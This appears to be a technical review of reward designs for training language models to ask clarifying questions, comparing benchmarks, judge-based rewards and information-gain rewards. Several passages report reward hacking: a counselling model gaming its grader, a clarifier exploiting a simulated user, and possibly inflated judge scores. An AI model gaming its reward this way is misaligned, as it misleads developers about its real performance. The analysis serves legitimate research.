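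ACT's simulations run during training because they depend on what the model has just written. Its longest run, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on just 250 conversations, took about 16 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Reinforcement learning with GRPO requires a similar amount of computing. Li, Wu and Meng sampled five rollouts per task for a model of the same size, and training took about 22 hours on eight of the faster H100s. Neither figure includes the computing used by the commercial models that played the user.

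STaR-GATE's scoring takes little compute, but it applies to the conversation as a whole. If the best conversation has three questions and only the second brought out anything useful, the model learns to ask all three. CollabLLM scores each reply separately, but it averages over only three continuations, so a single lucky success raises the average task score by a third of a point.

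## Can graders of question quality supply the reward?

CollabLLM simulates the rest of a conversation several times to find out whether a question was worth asking. Grading the question as soon as the agent asks it takes less compute. For example, if a developer has removed four details from a task, a language model can check whether the question is about one of them without waiting for the agent to finish the task. But the agent may learn to ask questions that score well without helping the user.

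### Grading against a list of missing details

Trinh and colleagues could have used Ask-F1, their combined measure of precision and recall, as the reward in their training run on HiL-Bench tasks. But one score at the end of a long attempt doesn't tell the model which questions were good. Trinh and colleagues therefore reward each question separately and add a term for coverage:

R = Σ r(q) + F ÷ B

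The sum runs over the agent's questions. The term r(q) is +0.3 if question q targets a blocker, and −0.1 if it misses or repeats a blocker that the agent has already resolved. B is the number of blockers in the task, and F is the number the agent asked about. A hit earns three times what a miss costs, so that the model keeps trying questions while it is still bad at them. (The paper also sets the coverage term to zero when F is zero, to discourage silence, but the fraction is zero in that case anyway.)

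Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, grade answers as well as questions. For their test, AskBench, a language model removed details from exam questions and listed what it had removed. One original question is about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain. The edited version mentions only a patient with chest pain and an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The list has four items: the patient's age, the medical history, the sudden onset and the ECG findings. Zhao and colleagues built their training data in the same way and used these rewards:

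| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the items | +0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about every item | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

The next table scores a bad question, a good one and a bundled one about the patient with chest pain. For the HiL-Bench reward, the four missing details count as blockers, so a hit also adds a quarter of a point for coverage.

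| Question | HiL-Bench | AskBench |
|---|---|---|
| "Could you tell me more about the patient?" | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| "What does the ECG show?" | 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 | +0.8 |
| One question asking for all four details | 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 | +1.0 |

Both rewards are higher for the precise question than for the vague one, but they differ on the bundled question. HiL-Bench's grader credits each question with at most one blocker, so four separate questions would earn 2.2 in total. AskBench gives the bundled question its top mark, although compound questions were the most common fault Pu and colleagues found in agents' questions.

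### Too many questions

A reward for coverage alone would lead to endless asking. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment with chemistry tools. When a 7-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for making the tool calls a question required, it averaged 18.33 calls per question, compared with the 3.15 required. Half of the calls were repeats, and in 97% of attempts the model used up its allowance without answering. When the reward also counted precision, the model made about three calls per question.

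HiL-Bench's penalty of 0.1 per miss is a fairly weak deterrent to unhelpful questions. On a task with four blockers, each hit adds 0.55 to the reward and offsets five misses, so asking a question raises the expected reward whenever its chance of hitting a new blocker is above about 15%. An agent that asks 14 questions, finds all four blockers and misses ten times scores 4 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.2. An agent that asks two questions and hits a blocker with each scores 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1. Their Ask-F1 scores are in the opposite order, at 44% and 67%. Trinh and colleagues write that their reward preserves the Ask-F1 objective, but it doesn't in cases like this.

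They trained Qwen3 32B separately on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision and recall both rose, so the model didn't start asking indiscriminately. The share of tasks passed also rose, which is encouraging because the reward doesn't depend on passing. Training on either kind of task also improved results on the other, though by less than training on that other kind directly.

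Thirty tasks are too few to measure the gain in pass rate precisely. If a model passes 15 of them, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%. Recall is measured more reliably, since each set of 30 tasks contains more than 100 blockers. Trinh and colleagues take the transfer between domains as evidence that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve on its own. The model may also have learned conventions that the two domains share. Every task in both domains has three to five blockers, and both domains use the same grader, which requires one narrow question per blocker. Tasks without blockers would help to separate these explanations.

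AskBench provides some evidence on needless questions. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO and tested it with three turns per conversation. On 400 questions with missing details, its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. The share of answers it gave only after obtaining every listed detail rose from 21% to 68%. It asked a redundant question, meaning one asked after the user had supplied every listed detail, in 3% of conversations. Supervised fine-tuning on similar dialogues reached 43% accuracy, with redundant questions in 11% of conversations.

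Zhao and colleagues also trained a second model to challenge false claims in the user's question, such as a wrong account of how a drug works. On 400 such questions, 89% of its answers came after it had corrected every false claim, up from 19% for the untrained model. But in 46% of conversations, it kept asking questions after it had dealt with all the false claims.

The reward table may explain this. As written, it gives −2.0 to any answer before the last turn, even if the user has already supplied every detail. It also rewards a repeated question again. If the rewards add up over a conversation, a model that asks two partial questions and then answers incorrectly receives 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.6, while one that answers correctly straight away receives −2.0. Every training question had something missing or false, so the models had no chance to learn that answering straight away can be right.

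On IN3, a separate collection of vague and clear instructions, the untrained model answered every clear instruction directly, while the two trained models did so for 62.5% and 50% of them. All the published rates are consistent with a test of only 17 vague and 8 clear instructions. If so, the trained models answered just three and four fewer clear instructions directly than the untrained model.

### Which details are worth a question?

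HiL-Bench and AskBench count every listed detail equally, but on a real software task, a missing error message may matter far more than a missing link to documentation. In *Asking What Matters* (ICML, 2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig tried to measure such differences before designing a reward.

The researchers began with 112 badly underspecified issues (bug reports and feature requests) and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 issues, leaving out one to three categories of information each time. A coding agent attempted 700 of the rewritten versions without asking questions. It solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when the issues were complete.

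Vijayvargiya and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit among the categories. Suppose the agent solves 10% of issues with neither an error message nor version numbers, 30% with only the error message, 20% with only the version numbers and 50% with both. Adding the error message raises the rate by 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. The version numbers add 10 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, so their value is 15. Together the two values account for the whole 40-point gain. With six categories, the calculation averages each category's gain over every possible order of adding them.

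The researchers applied this to statistical models that predicted the agent's success from the categories present in each issue. They then scaled the results into weights:

| Category | Weight in the reward | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
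| Steps to reproduce the problem | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

(CLARITI is the model they went on to train.)

The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge. The weights also come from the average size of each category's effect on the predictions, whether that effect was good or bad. The paper is also inconsistent about which information people usually omit. In the text, 65% of underspecified issues lack the expected behaviour and 33% lack error information, but the table reverses these figures. If the table is right, the most important category is also the one most often missing, which undercuts the paper's argument that the two differ.

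The reward itself is the average of four scores, each given by a language model:

| Score | How the judge calculates it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | 1 − the share of questions that the incomplete issue already answers | Asking for an exit code that the issue states |
| Diversity | 1 − the share of questions that resemble one another or those asked about other issues | Stock questions that fit any bug report |
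| Answerability | The share of questions that the complete issue answers | Asking about internals that the user can't see |
| Relevance | The average weight of the questions' categories | Asking about things that rarely help |

If more than half of a model's questions fail either of the first two checks, the model gets zero for the later ones. The order matters because a redundant question is easy to answer and would earn points for answerability without the first check. Each score is a share or an average, so a model can't gain just by asking more questions, as it can under the HiL-Bench reward. But a single excellent question can outscore three good ones that together cover all the missing information.

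Vijayvargiya and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 3,000 examples and then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 more issues. The resulting model, CLARITI, only asks questions. GPT-5 plays the user and answers them from the complete issue, and a separate coding agent works on the issue. The table shows the results on 250 issues.

| Who asks | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
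| Nobody | 22.4% | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B after supervised fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI trained without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Nobody, with the complete issue | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It led by 92 issues to 89, but a test of this size can't rule out a difference of several points in either direction. The reduction in questions is more convincing. CLARITI asked roughly one answerable question per issue and GPT-5 nearly two, yet the coding agent did equally well with both, which supports the idea that what a question is about matters more than how many are asked.

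The comparison without the answerability score is harder to interpret. The share of answerable questions fell by only three points, but the share of issues solved fell by twelve. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the drop in solved issues to useless questions cluttering the agent's instructions. A three-point change seems too small to explain that drop, especially as the fine-tuned model had a higher share of answerable questions than CLARITI and solved hardly more issues than an agent with no help. Some of the gap may come from chance differences between training runs.

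### Vague questions

Some rewards give full marks to a vague question if answering it would draw on hidden information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to question a simulated expert before GPT-4o wrote a document, such as a lesson plan. They hid the expert's procedure and the requirements for the document. A question earned 1 if the simulated expert would use at least one sentence of this hidden text to answer it, and 0 otherwise.

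This worked by their main measure, since with up to five questions per task, the finished documents met 65% of the requirements, compared with 50% when the untrained model asked. But the reward doesn't distinguish a precise question from a broad one, or a new question from a repeated one. For example, when planning maths lessons for young children, the trained model asked the user how to create a flexible framework that adapts to the pupils' engagement. The simulated expert can answer from the hidden procedure, so the model is rewarded for asking. A real teacher who came for a lesson plan might feel that the assistant was asking them to do the work.

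Huang and colleagues consider such questions deeper than those of other models. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of outputs and preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time, against 20% for OpenAI's o3-mini. However, the annotators were instructed to favour questions that inspire new ideas over ones that clarify details, so a user with a particular outcome in mind might choose differently.

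HiL-Bench's judge rejects broad questions, and CLARITI's marks a request such as "provide more details" as unanswerable.

### Pleasing the judge

A judge with a list of blockers only has to match a question to an entry. On human-labelled questions, 97% of the questions that HiL-Bench's judge accepted were valid, and it accepted 91% of the valid ones. Without a list, the judge has to decide what makes a question good.

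Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, used a judge of this kind to train Qwen2.5 7B for booking tasks such as reserving a hotel or a train. The training data, SpeakER, consists of about 25,000 synthetic dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them by adding ambiguities to existing conversations, and the researchers kept only those in which clarifying questions led to a completed booking. The reward has two parts:

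R = format + clarification

The format part is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its question between the right markers, with partial credit if one of them is missing. The clarification part is 1 if the judge considers the question relevant, clear, specific, connected to the conversation and constructive. It is 0 for a poor question or none at all. A model can therefore earn the full 2 points only by asking something, even when the user has said everything necessary. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't penalize needless questions. (A method called PPP includes the user's effort in its reward.)

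The trained model completed 46.2% of bookings with a simulated user, up from 25.6%. Its conversations fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8, so it evidently didn't ask too many questions. But the judge's reward may not explain the improvement. DPO on pairs of dialogues with and without the clarifying questions reached 45.7%, and its results varied by more than three points between test runs. The test bookings also came from the same collection as the seeds for the training dialogues, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

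Both parts of the SpeakRL reward levelled off early in training. When every rollout in a group earns 2 points, GRPO gets no training signal from that group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that this holds for any judge whose score is constant across a group. The model's questions also grew longer, from about ten tokens at first. Acikgoz and colleagues see this as a sign of richer questions, but the judge may just have given longer questions higher scores.

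Judges can disagree even with a list. Zhao and colleagues had three models grade 50 AskBench conversations. The models agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 96% to 98% of cases, but on the scores for the earlier turns in only 60% to 80%. The part of the reward meant to teach good questions was therefore less reliable than the part for the final answer. If a lenient judge decides that "Could you tell me more about the patient?" covers the medical history, the question earns +0.8 instead of −0.8.

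Some of the AskBench results also suggest that the models may have learned to write answers that the judge model accepts too easily. After training to challenge false claims, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 99.2% on ordinary, complete medical exam questions, up from 65.3% and above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 30.9% to 78.1%. Training to challenge false claims is unlikely to have taught the model so much medicine and science, and the same judge model graded its answers in training and in testing. Zhao and colleagues used other judges to check only the results on questions with missing details, so those checks don't show whether the judge inflated these scores.

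*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling model that learned to exploit its grader, a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The grader's scores kept rising, but the counselling model's score on a separate test of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. It had picked up habits that the grader scored highly, such as combining several questions into one. About 60% of its replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start of training.

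To fix this, they had another language model read a sample of replies every five training steps, look for habits that were earning high scores, and write a penalty for any that seemed undesirable. Each penalty took half a point off every reply that showed the habit. With these penalties, the counselling model finished at 3.80. This method would also suit a judge of clarifying questions, because a developer can't list in advance every habit the judge will reward.

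## Can a question be rewarded by how much its answer helps?

A developer can score a question without a judge by measuring how much the reply raises the probability that a language model assigns to the right outcome. Researchers call this increase information gain.

Suppose a user wants to delete the 2023 folder, and the model assigns that goal a probability of 0.2. The model asks which folder the user means, and the reply raises the probability to 0.8.

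gain = ln(probability after ÷ probability before) = ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

If the model asks, "Just to be sure, shall I go ahead with the old reports?", the user's yes adds no information. The probability stays at 0.2 and the gain is ln 1 = 0, however fluent the question was. A confusing reply that lowers the probability to 0.1 gives a gain of −0.69. Because the gains are logarithmic, they add up across questions. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 and then to 0.8 earns 0.69 each time, the same total as going from 0.2 to 0.8 in one step, so a model can't earn more by splitting a question in two.

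The developer measures the gain by giving the model the true goal as text and comparing the probability it assigns to each token with and without the reply. This requires a known goal or answer during training, but no judge.

### A separate model that asks

Deng and colleagues used this reward to train a clarifier, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that asks questions on an agent's behalf. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and either stays silent or writes one question for the user. The user's reply goes into the agent's history, and the agent continues its task. The training changes only the clarifier.

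The tasks come from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles simulated customers of a shop or an airline. In one task, a customer wants to exchange some sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. The clarifier could ask the customer to confirm the exchange they just requested, or ask how they want to pay. The reward is the change in the average log-probability of the goal's tokens. The confirmation question moved this average from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05, while the payment question moved it to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. In ordinary probabilities, a typical token of the goal went from 3.8% to 3.6% with the confirmation question and to 7.3% with the payment question. Asking nothing earns a reward of 0, so the clarifier can learn when not to ask without anyone labelling which requests are ambiguous.

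Deng and colleagues trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, at 2,676 points in 500 shop conversations, comparing eight sampled responses at each point. They then paired it with five agents.

| Agent | Success, no clarifier | Success, trained clarifier | Steps, no clarifier | Steps, trained clarifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 17.8% | 24.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 21.2% | 24.0 | 19.5 |
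| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 40.0% | 18.1 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.7% | 23.5 | 23.8 |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 16.5% | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| Average | 23.6% | 27.3% | 24.6 | 24.9 |

The main result is a gain of 3.7 percentage points with 0.3 extra steps. This figure weights the two settings equally, though the airline has 50 tasks and the shop has 115. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points. In the shop, three of the five agents improved by 0.9 points, or one task each. Still, every agent improved in both settings, including the airline, which the clarifier had never seen in training.

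τ-bench may also leave little for a clarifier to do. When the user told Qwen3-8B everything at the start, the agent succeeded on 18% of tasks, compared with 15.4% when details were missing and nobody asked. The clarifier recovered nearly all of that difference, but most of the failures had other causes. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, by a different group, points the same way. That paper reran the clarifier with the same agent and found that it raised success from 17.4% to 22.9%. A system that never asked the user and only checked facts with tools did equally well. One that chose between the two reached 28.2%, using the same kind of reward for both: gain towards the user's goal for questions to the user, and gain towards the next correct action for queries to the tools.

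One of Deng and colleagues' comparisons is hard to interpret. When they rewarded the model only for the probability after the reply, without subtracting the probability before it, average success fell to 12.8%. But all eight candidates at a given point share the same starting probability, so subtracting it leaves their advantages unchanged. The drop must come from how the two versions scored silence, or from chance.

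### CIGAsk

CIGAsk, which Li, Wu and Meng published in September 2026, trains a single model both to ask clarifying questions and to answer. In one task, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. A model prompted but not trained to ask questions responded, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked, "Which period are you asking about?", learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

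CIGAsk scores each question by the gain towards the correct answer:

gain = ln P₀(answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P₀(answer | same conversation, reply removed)

P₀ is the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to the answer. The question stays in both versions of the conversation, so its wording alone can't increase the reward. Deng and colleagues remove the whole exchange, so a question that repeats part of the goal could raise its own score. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so a reply that raises the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a reward of about 0.42.

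At the end of the conversation, the model gets a score for its answer, from 0 to 1, and a bonus or penalty of 0.3 that depends on whether it asked when it should have. This is what the final reward comes to if the answer is entirely right or entirely wrong:

| Request | What the model does | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks, then answers correctly | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses correctly | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
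| Ambiguous | Asks, then answers wrongly | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses wrongly | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |
| Clear | Answers correctly | 1 |
| Clear | Asks, then answers correctly | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

Unlike a completion reward, this reward is 0.6 lower for a lucky guess than for asking. But someone has to label every training request as ambiguous or clear. Deng and colleagues' clarifier doesn't need these labels.

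The training handles the two kinds of reward separately. It compares each rollout's final reward with those of other rollouts on the same task and applies the result to every token, as GRPO normally does. It compares the gain from a question only with the gains from other questions in the group, and applies the result only to that question. A good question can therefore get credit even if the model then misreads the table.

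Li, Wu and Meng trained separate models on PACIFIC, the questions about company accounts used to test ACT, on Abg-CoQA, the questions about short stories, and on AmbigNQ, a set of factual queries of which 79% are ambiguous. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model first went through supervised fine-tuning on about 1,300 example conversations. Reinforcement learning then raised its score from 58.1 to 79.5 on PACIFIC, from 63.8 to 72.4 on Abg-CoQA, and from 10.9 to 51.1 on AmbigNQ. (The first two scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the third counts exact matches.)

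They also removed each part of the reward in turn on PACIFIC:

| Reward for questions | Score, all answers | Score, answers after a question | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and bonus | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Bonus only | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Gain only | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus mostly determines how often the model asks, and the gain seems to make its questions more useful. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may not replicate.

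With the full method, the model asked for clarification on 87% of PACIFIC's ambiguous requests and 26% of the rest. Li, Wu and Meng describe this as strongly selective, but because only 16% of the requests are ambiguous, roughly six in ten of the model's clarifying questions were about requests that people had labelled clear. Adding the gain to the bonus made this slightly worse, perhaps because a reply that restates a clear request can still make the answer more probable. The results also depend on the base model. With Gemma 2 9B, the same training produced a model that asked on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones.

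The model that measures the gain doesn't always have to be frozen, though freezing may be important for CIGAsk. When Li, Wu and Meng measured the gain with the model in training, the score fell to 60.7 and the model asked on only 23% of ambiguous questions. They argue that the reward drifts when a model grades its own questions. But Deng and colleagues also used the model in training and still got an improvement. So did Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*. They trained models to play Twenty Questions with a reward for each rise in the probability of the secret word. Their 4-billion-parameter model found 33.7% of new words, against 24.4% for one trained with GRPO on whole games.

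### A model that never asks

Li, Wu and Meng acknowledge that information gain gives no signal when a rollout contains no question. A model that never asks can't learn to ask this way, because there is no reply to measure.

The bonus is supposed to fill this gap, but it can't if no rollout in a group asks a question, because they all lose the same 0.3. The fine-tuning doesn't seem to have helped much either, since the fine-tuned model never asked for clarification on the test questions. Reinforcement learning must have started from occasional clarifying questions that random sampling produced.

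Suppose the model asks a question in 1% of its rollouts. With five rollouts per task, about one group in twenty contains a question, which the bonus can reinforce. But a question's information gain counts only in comparison with other questions in the same group, so a group's only question gets no credit for its gain. Only about one group in a thousand would have two rollouts that ask. The bonus therefore has to make questions common before information gain can make them better, which is consistent with the "gain only" model's low ask rate.

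Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *InfoPO* that a reward for information cannot help if all the sampled attempts are useless. They also show why the reward is worth having once some attempts are useful. At the start of training a 7-billion-parameter model, all the rollouts in a group had the same outcome in 31% to 76% of groups, depending on the test. The model learns nothing from a completion reward in those groups, but the replies can still differ in how much they helped.

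### Compared with a judge

Deng and colleagues also trained a clarifier using a language-model judge that ranked its questions by quality and relevance. With the Qwen3-8B agent, this clarifier matched the information-gain version on the shop tasks, at 18.3%. On the airline tasks it scored 8.0%, which is worse than having no clarifier, while the information-gain version scored 17.3%. The gap between the two clarifiers is about five of the 50 airline tasks, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The judge also had no list of missing details to check the questions against, which makes it more like SpeakRL's judge than HiL-Bench's.

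The choice between the two kinds of reward is less obvious when the developer has a list of the missing details. Both require someone to know what the user really wants, and a developer who has removed details from a task has both the list and the original task. Information gain doesn't need a judge, and it can give more weight to the details that matter most. For example, a question about the year earns a lot if the requested figure varies by year, and little if it doesn't.

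But a fact's weight depends on how many tokens it takes up in the goal, because Deng and colleagues average over the goal's tokens. Suppose a goal has 40 tokens, ten of which spell out a gift-card number and one of which is a shoe size. If a reply raises the probability of each token it concerns from 0.1 to 0.9, the reward is 10 × ln 9 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.55 for the card number and only 0.055 for the size. A shop assistant might care more about the size. The clarifier is also rewarded for asking about facts that the agent could have looked up. Deng and colleagues tell it in its prompt not to ask for these, but the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

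A model can also exploit the simulated user instead of a judge. Before Deng and colleagues switched to their strict simulator, the clarifier learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add.

A simulator's mistakes also do damage, because a wrong reply lowers the score of a good question. Li, Wu and Meng tried a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user. In one case it was told that the user wanted selling and administrative expenses, but when the assistant asked which expense, it replied "research and development". In a check of eight cases, only one of its replies matched the user's intended request, while a 7-billion-parameter simulator got all eight right. Training with the weaker simulator lowered the PACIFIC score from 79.5 to 67.7.

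### When several outcomes would do

A question about a company's accounts has one right answer, but many different cover letters could satisfy a user who asks for one. A reward that measures how much a question helps the model towards a single reference response, as STaR-GATE's does, favours questions about whatever that response happens to mention. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that training towards a single reference may make a model's outputs less varied when a task has several good solutions.

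One remedy, used by Deng and colleagues, is to measure the gain towards the user's goal instead of towards a finished answer. Several bookings could satisfy the goal "a morning flight under $300", and any reply that reveals one of those conditions makes the goal more probable. But somebody has to write down the complete goal, and a user with no firm preferences doesn't have one.

Kong and colleagues compute this part of the reward without a reference, by measuring how much the reply changes the probability of the agent's own next action, compared with the same conversation in which "No information found" replaces the reply. This works for a cover letter as well as for a database query. But a reply can change the agent's next action without improving it. A model trained on this reward alone averaged 0.312 across three sets of tasks, barely above the untrained model's 0.267. Adding a completion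 reward raised the average to 0.455, so the method still needs some way to tell whether the task succeeded.

The reward can also be averaged over the goals the user might have. Suppose the user wants one of four equally likely folders. Asking "Is it the archive?" gets a reward of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if the user does want the archive. Otherwise it only raises the right folder's probability from 1/4 to 1/3, for a reward of ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29. The average is 0.56. A question that splits the folders into two pairs always gets ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average always favours the better question, while a reward based on the true goal sometimes scores the worse one higher because of a lucky guess. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, combined this average, called expected information gain, with a reward for finding the answer.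 The combination more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's success at Twenty Questions. The skill hardly carried over to medical diagnosis, where accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and a 14-billion-parameter model did not improve there at all. The average is also much easier to calculate when replies are yes or no than when the user can say anything.

*CLAIM* (2026) chooses questions for a training set by how much they reduce the variety of possible answers. Several language models answer the request before and after a simulated reply to each question, a program groups their answers by meaning, and the best question is the one that most reduces the entropy across the groups. If half the answers are about soccer and half about American football before the reply, and all are about soccer after it, the entropy falls from ln 2 to 0. A fall in entropy is less informative for requests such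 as cover letters, because the answers would still differ after the user had supplied every detail. The models can also agree on a wrong answer.

For open-ended requests, counting the details a question uncovers may be more practical than calculating probabilities. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* takes complete requests that people sent to a commercial assistant, hides some of the details, and rewards a question for how many hidden details it uncovers and for the quality of the answers that could follow. A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way asked questions on 88% to 91% of the vague requests and 5% of the complete ones. Its final answers also covered more of what the user wanted, and the score on the vaguest requests rose from 0.38 to 0.67. Supervised fine-tuning on the best-scoring conversations had already raised that score to 0.63, so most of the improvement didn't require reinforcement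 learning.

Counting allows any answer that respects the user's details, but it again requires the list that information gain was supposed to make unnecessary. It also encourages the model to pack several requests into one question, which real users may find tiresome. The list is fixed in advance, but someone shopping for a laptop may not know what they want until they see the options.

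## How can a model learn when to stop asking?

Rewarding helpful questions without also rewarding brevity encourages a model to keep asking. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Reasoning While Asking*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve maths problems with a simulated user. The model averaged 2.63 turns per problem with a bonus for helpful questions, and 1.80 when the bonus also favoured shorter exchanges. When the bonus favoured short exchanges regardless of helpfulness, the model settled on answers too early, and its accuracy was 25.1%, compared with 32.7% for the combined bonus.

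Asking too many questions can also make an agent worse at its task. When Deng and colleagues let their clarifier ask more questions, the agents' success rose at first and then levelled off or fell, most clearly on the airline tasks. The researchers suggest that the extra exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the agent.

Researchers have tried charging the model for each question, giving it a budget, and showing it examples of when it knows enough to stop.

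### When is a question worth its price?

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, write the price into the model's instructions, so that one model can ask freely or rarely. The reward is:

reward = accuracy − α × questions − β × words in the final answer

Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100, α is the penalty for each question, and β is the penalty for each word. The model can also give several answers at once, so the user has one less reply to write but more to read.

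In one of the prompt's examples, a user asks when the first Harry Potter came out in the US, which could mean the book (1998) or the film (2001). Suppose that the two readings are equally likely, that the model knows both dates, and that it loses 10 points for asking a question.

| What the model does | Expected accuracy | Words | Reward, β = 0.1 | Reward, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses one date | 50 | 1 | 49.9 | 45 |
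| Asks, then answers | 100 | 1 | 89.9 | 85 |
| Gives both dates | 100 | 15 | 98.5 | 25 |

When the penalty for extra words is small, the model should give both dates unless the penalty for asking a question is below 1.4 points. When the penalty for extra words is large, as it might be for a voice assistant, giving both dates is the worst choice. Asking then beats guessing as long as the penalty for a question is below 50 points, the amount the user's reply adds to expected accuracy.

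The gain from asking depends on the model as well as the request. On ambiguous AmbigQA queries, an untrained 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored 14.3 when it always answered and 16.3 when it always asked first, a gain of about 2 points. On PACIFIC, which contains questions about company accounts, asking raised the score from 52.3 to 62.7. A penalty of 5 points per question would therefore rule out most questions on AmbigQA but allow many on PACIFIC, although AmbigQA's queries are no less ambiguous.

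### Training a model to follow the price

In training, a program picks one reading of an ambiguous query and gives it to a simulated user, which passes only the query's wording to the assistant. The assistant can give one or several answers, either immediately or after asking one question. The simulated user then picks out the part of the reply that fits the intended reading, and the program compares that part with the correct answer. Each conversation has a randomly chosen penalty of 0, 2 or 20 points per question and 0.1, 0.7 or 5 points per word.

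A lucky guess could still earn the highest reward. For each query and pair of penalties, Berant and colleagues therefore group the conversations by what the assistant did, such as "ask, then answer", and average the rewards over all the readings, so a guess that suits only some users gets a middling average. They then train the model with supervised fine-tuning on the best conversations from the best group. They run this process three times. After one round, skipping the grouping lowered the average reward on ambiguous AmbigQA queries from 2.0 to −11.5, but made only a one-point difference on PACIFIC.

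The table shows how often the trained Gemma model asked a question on AmbigQA, compared with two Gemini models that received the penalties in a prompt but had no such training.

| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking increased. Both Gemini models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond to penalties better. When the trained model was given penalties it hadn't seen in training, its ask rate changed smoothly between its rates at the neighbouring training penalties. It seems to have learned to adjust how often it asks to the size of the penalty, which is more useful than learning a separate response to each of three penalties.

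The model was less reliable on individual queries. When the penalty for asking a question rose from 0 to 20, the best decision about asking changed for some queries, and the model made the right change on 45% of these in AmbigQA and 62% in PACIFIC. It rarely learned when to switch to or from giving several answers as the penalty for words changed (9% and 14%). Averaged over all penalties, it also asked on 26% of the clear AmbigQA queries and 21% of the clear PACIFIC ones. The reward partly explains this, since the model loses nothing by asking when the penalty is zero. Even the best choices, estimated with hindsight, included asking on 20% and 16% of these queries.

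The penalty is the same for each question regardless of length, so the model can avoid further penalties by combining several requests into one question. Because the assistant could ask only once, the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn to stop after two or three questions.

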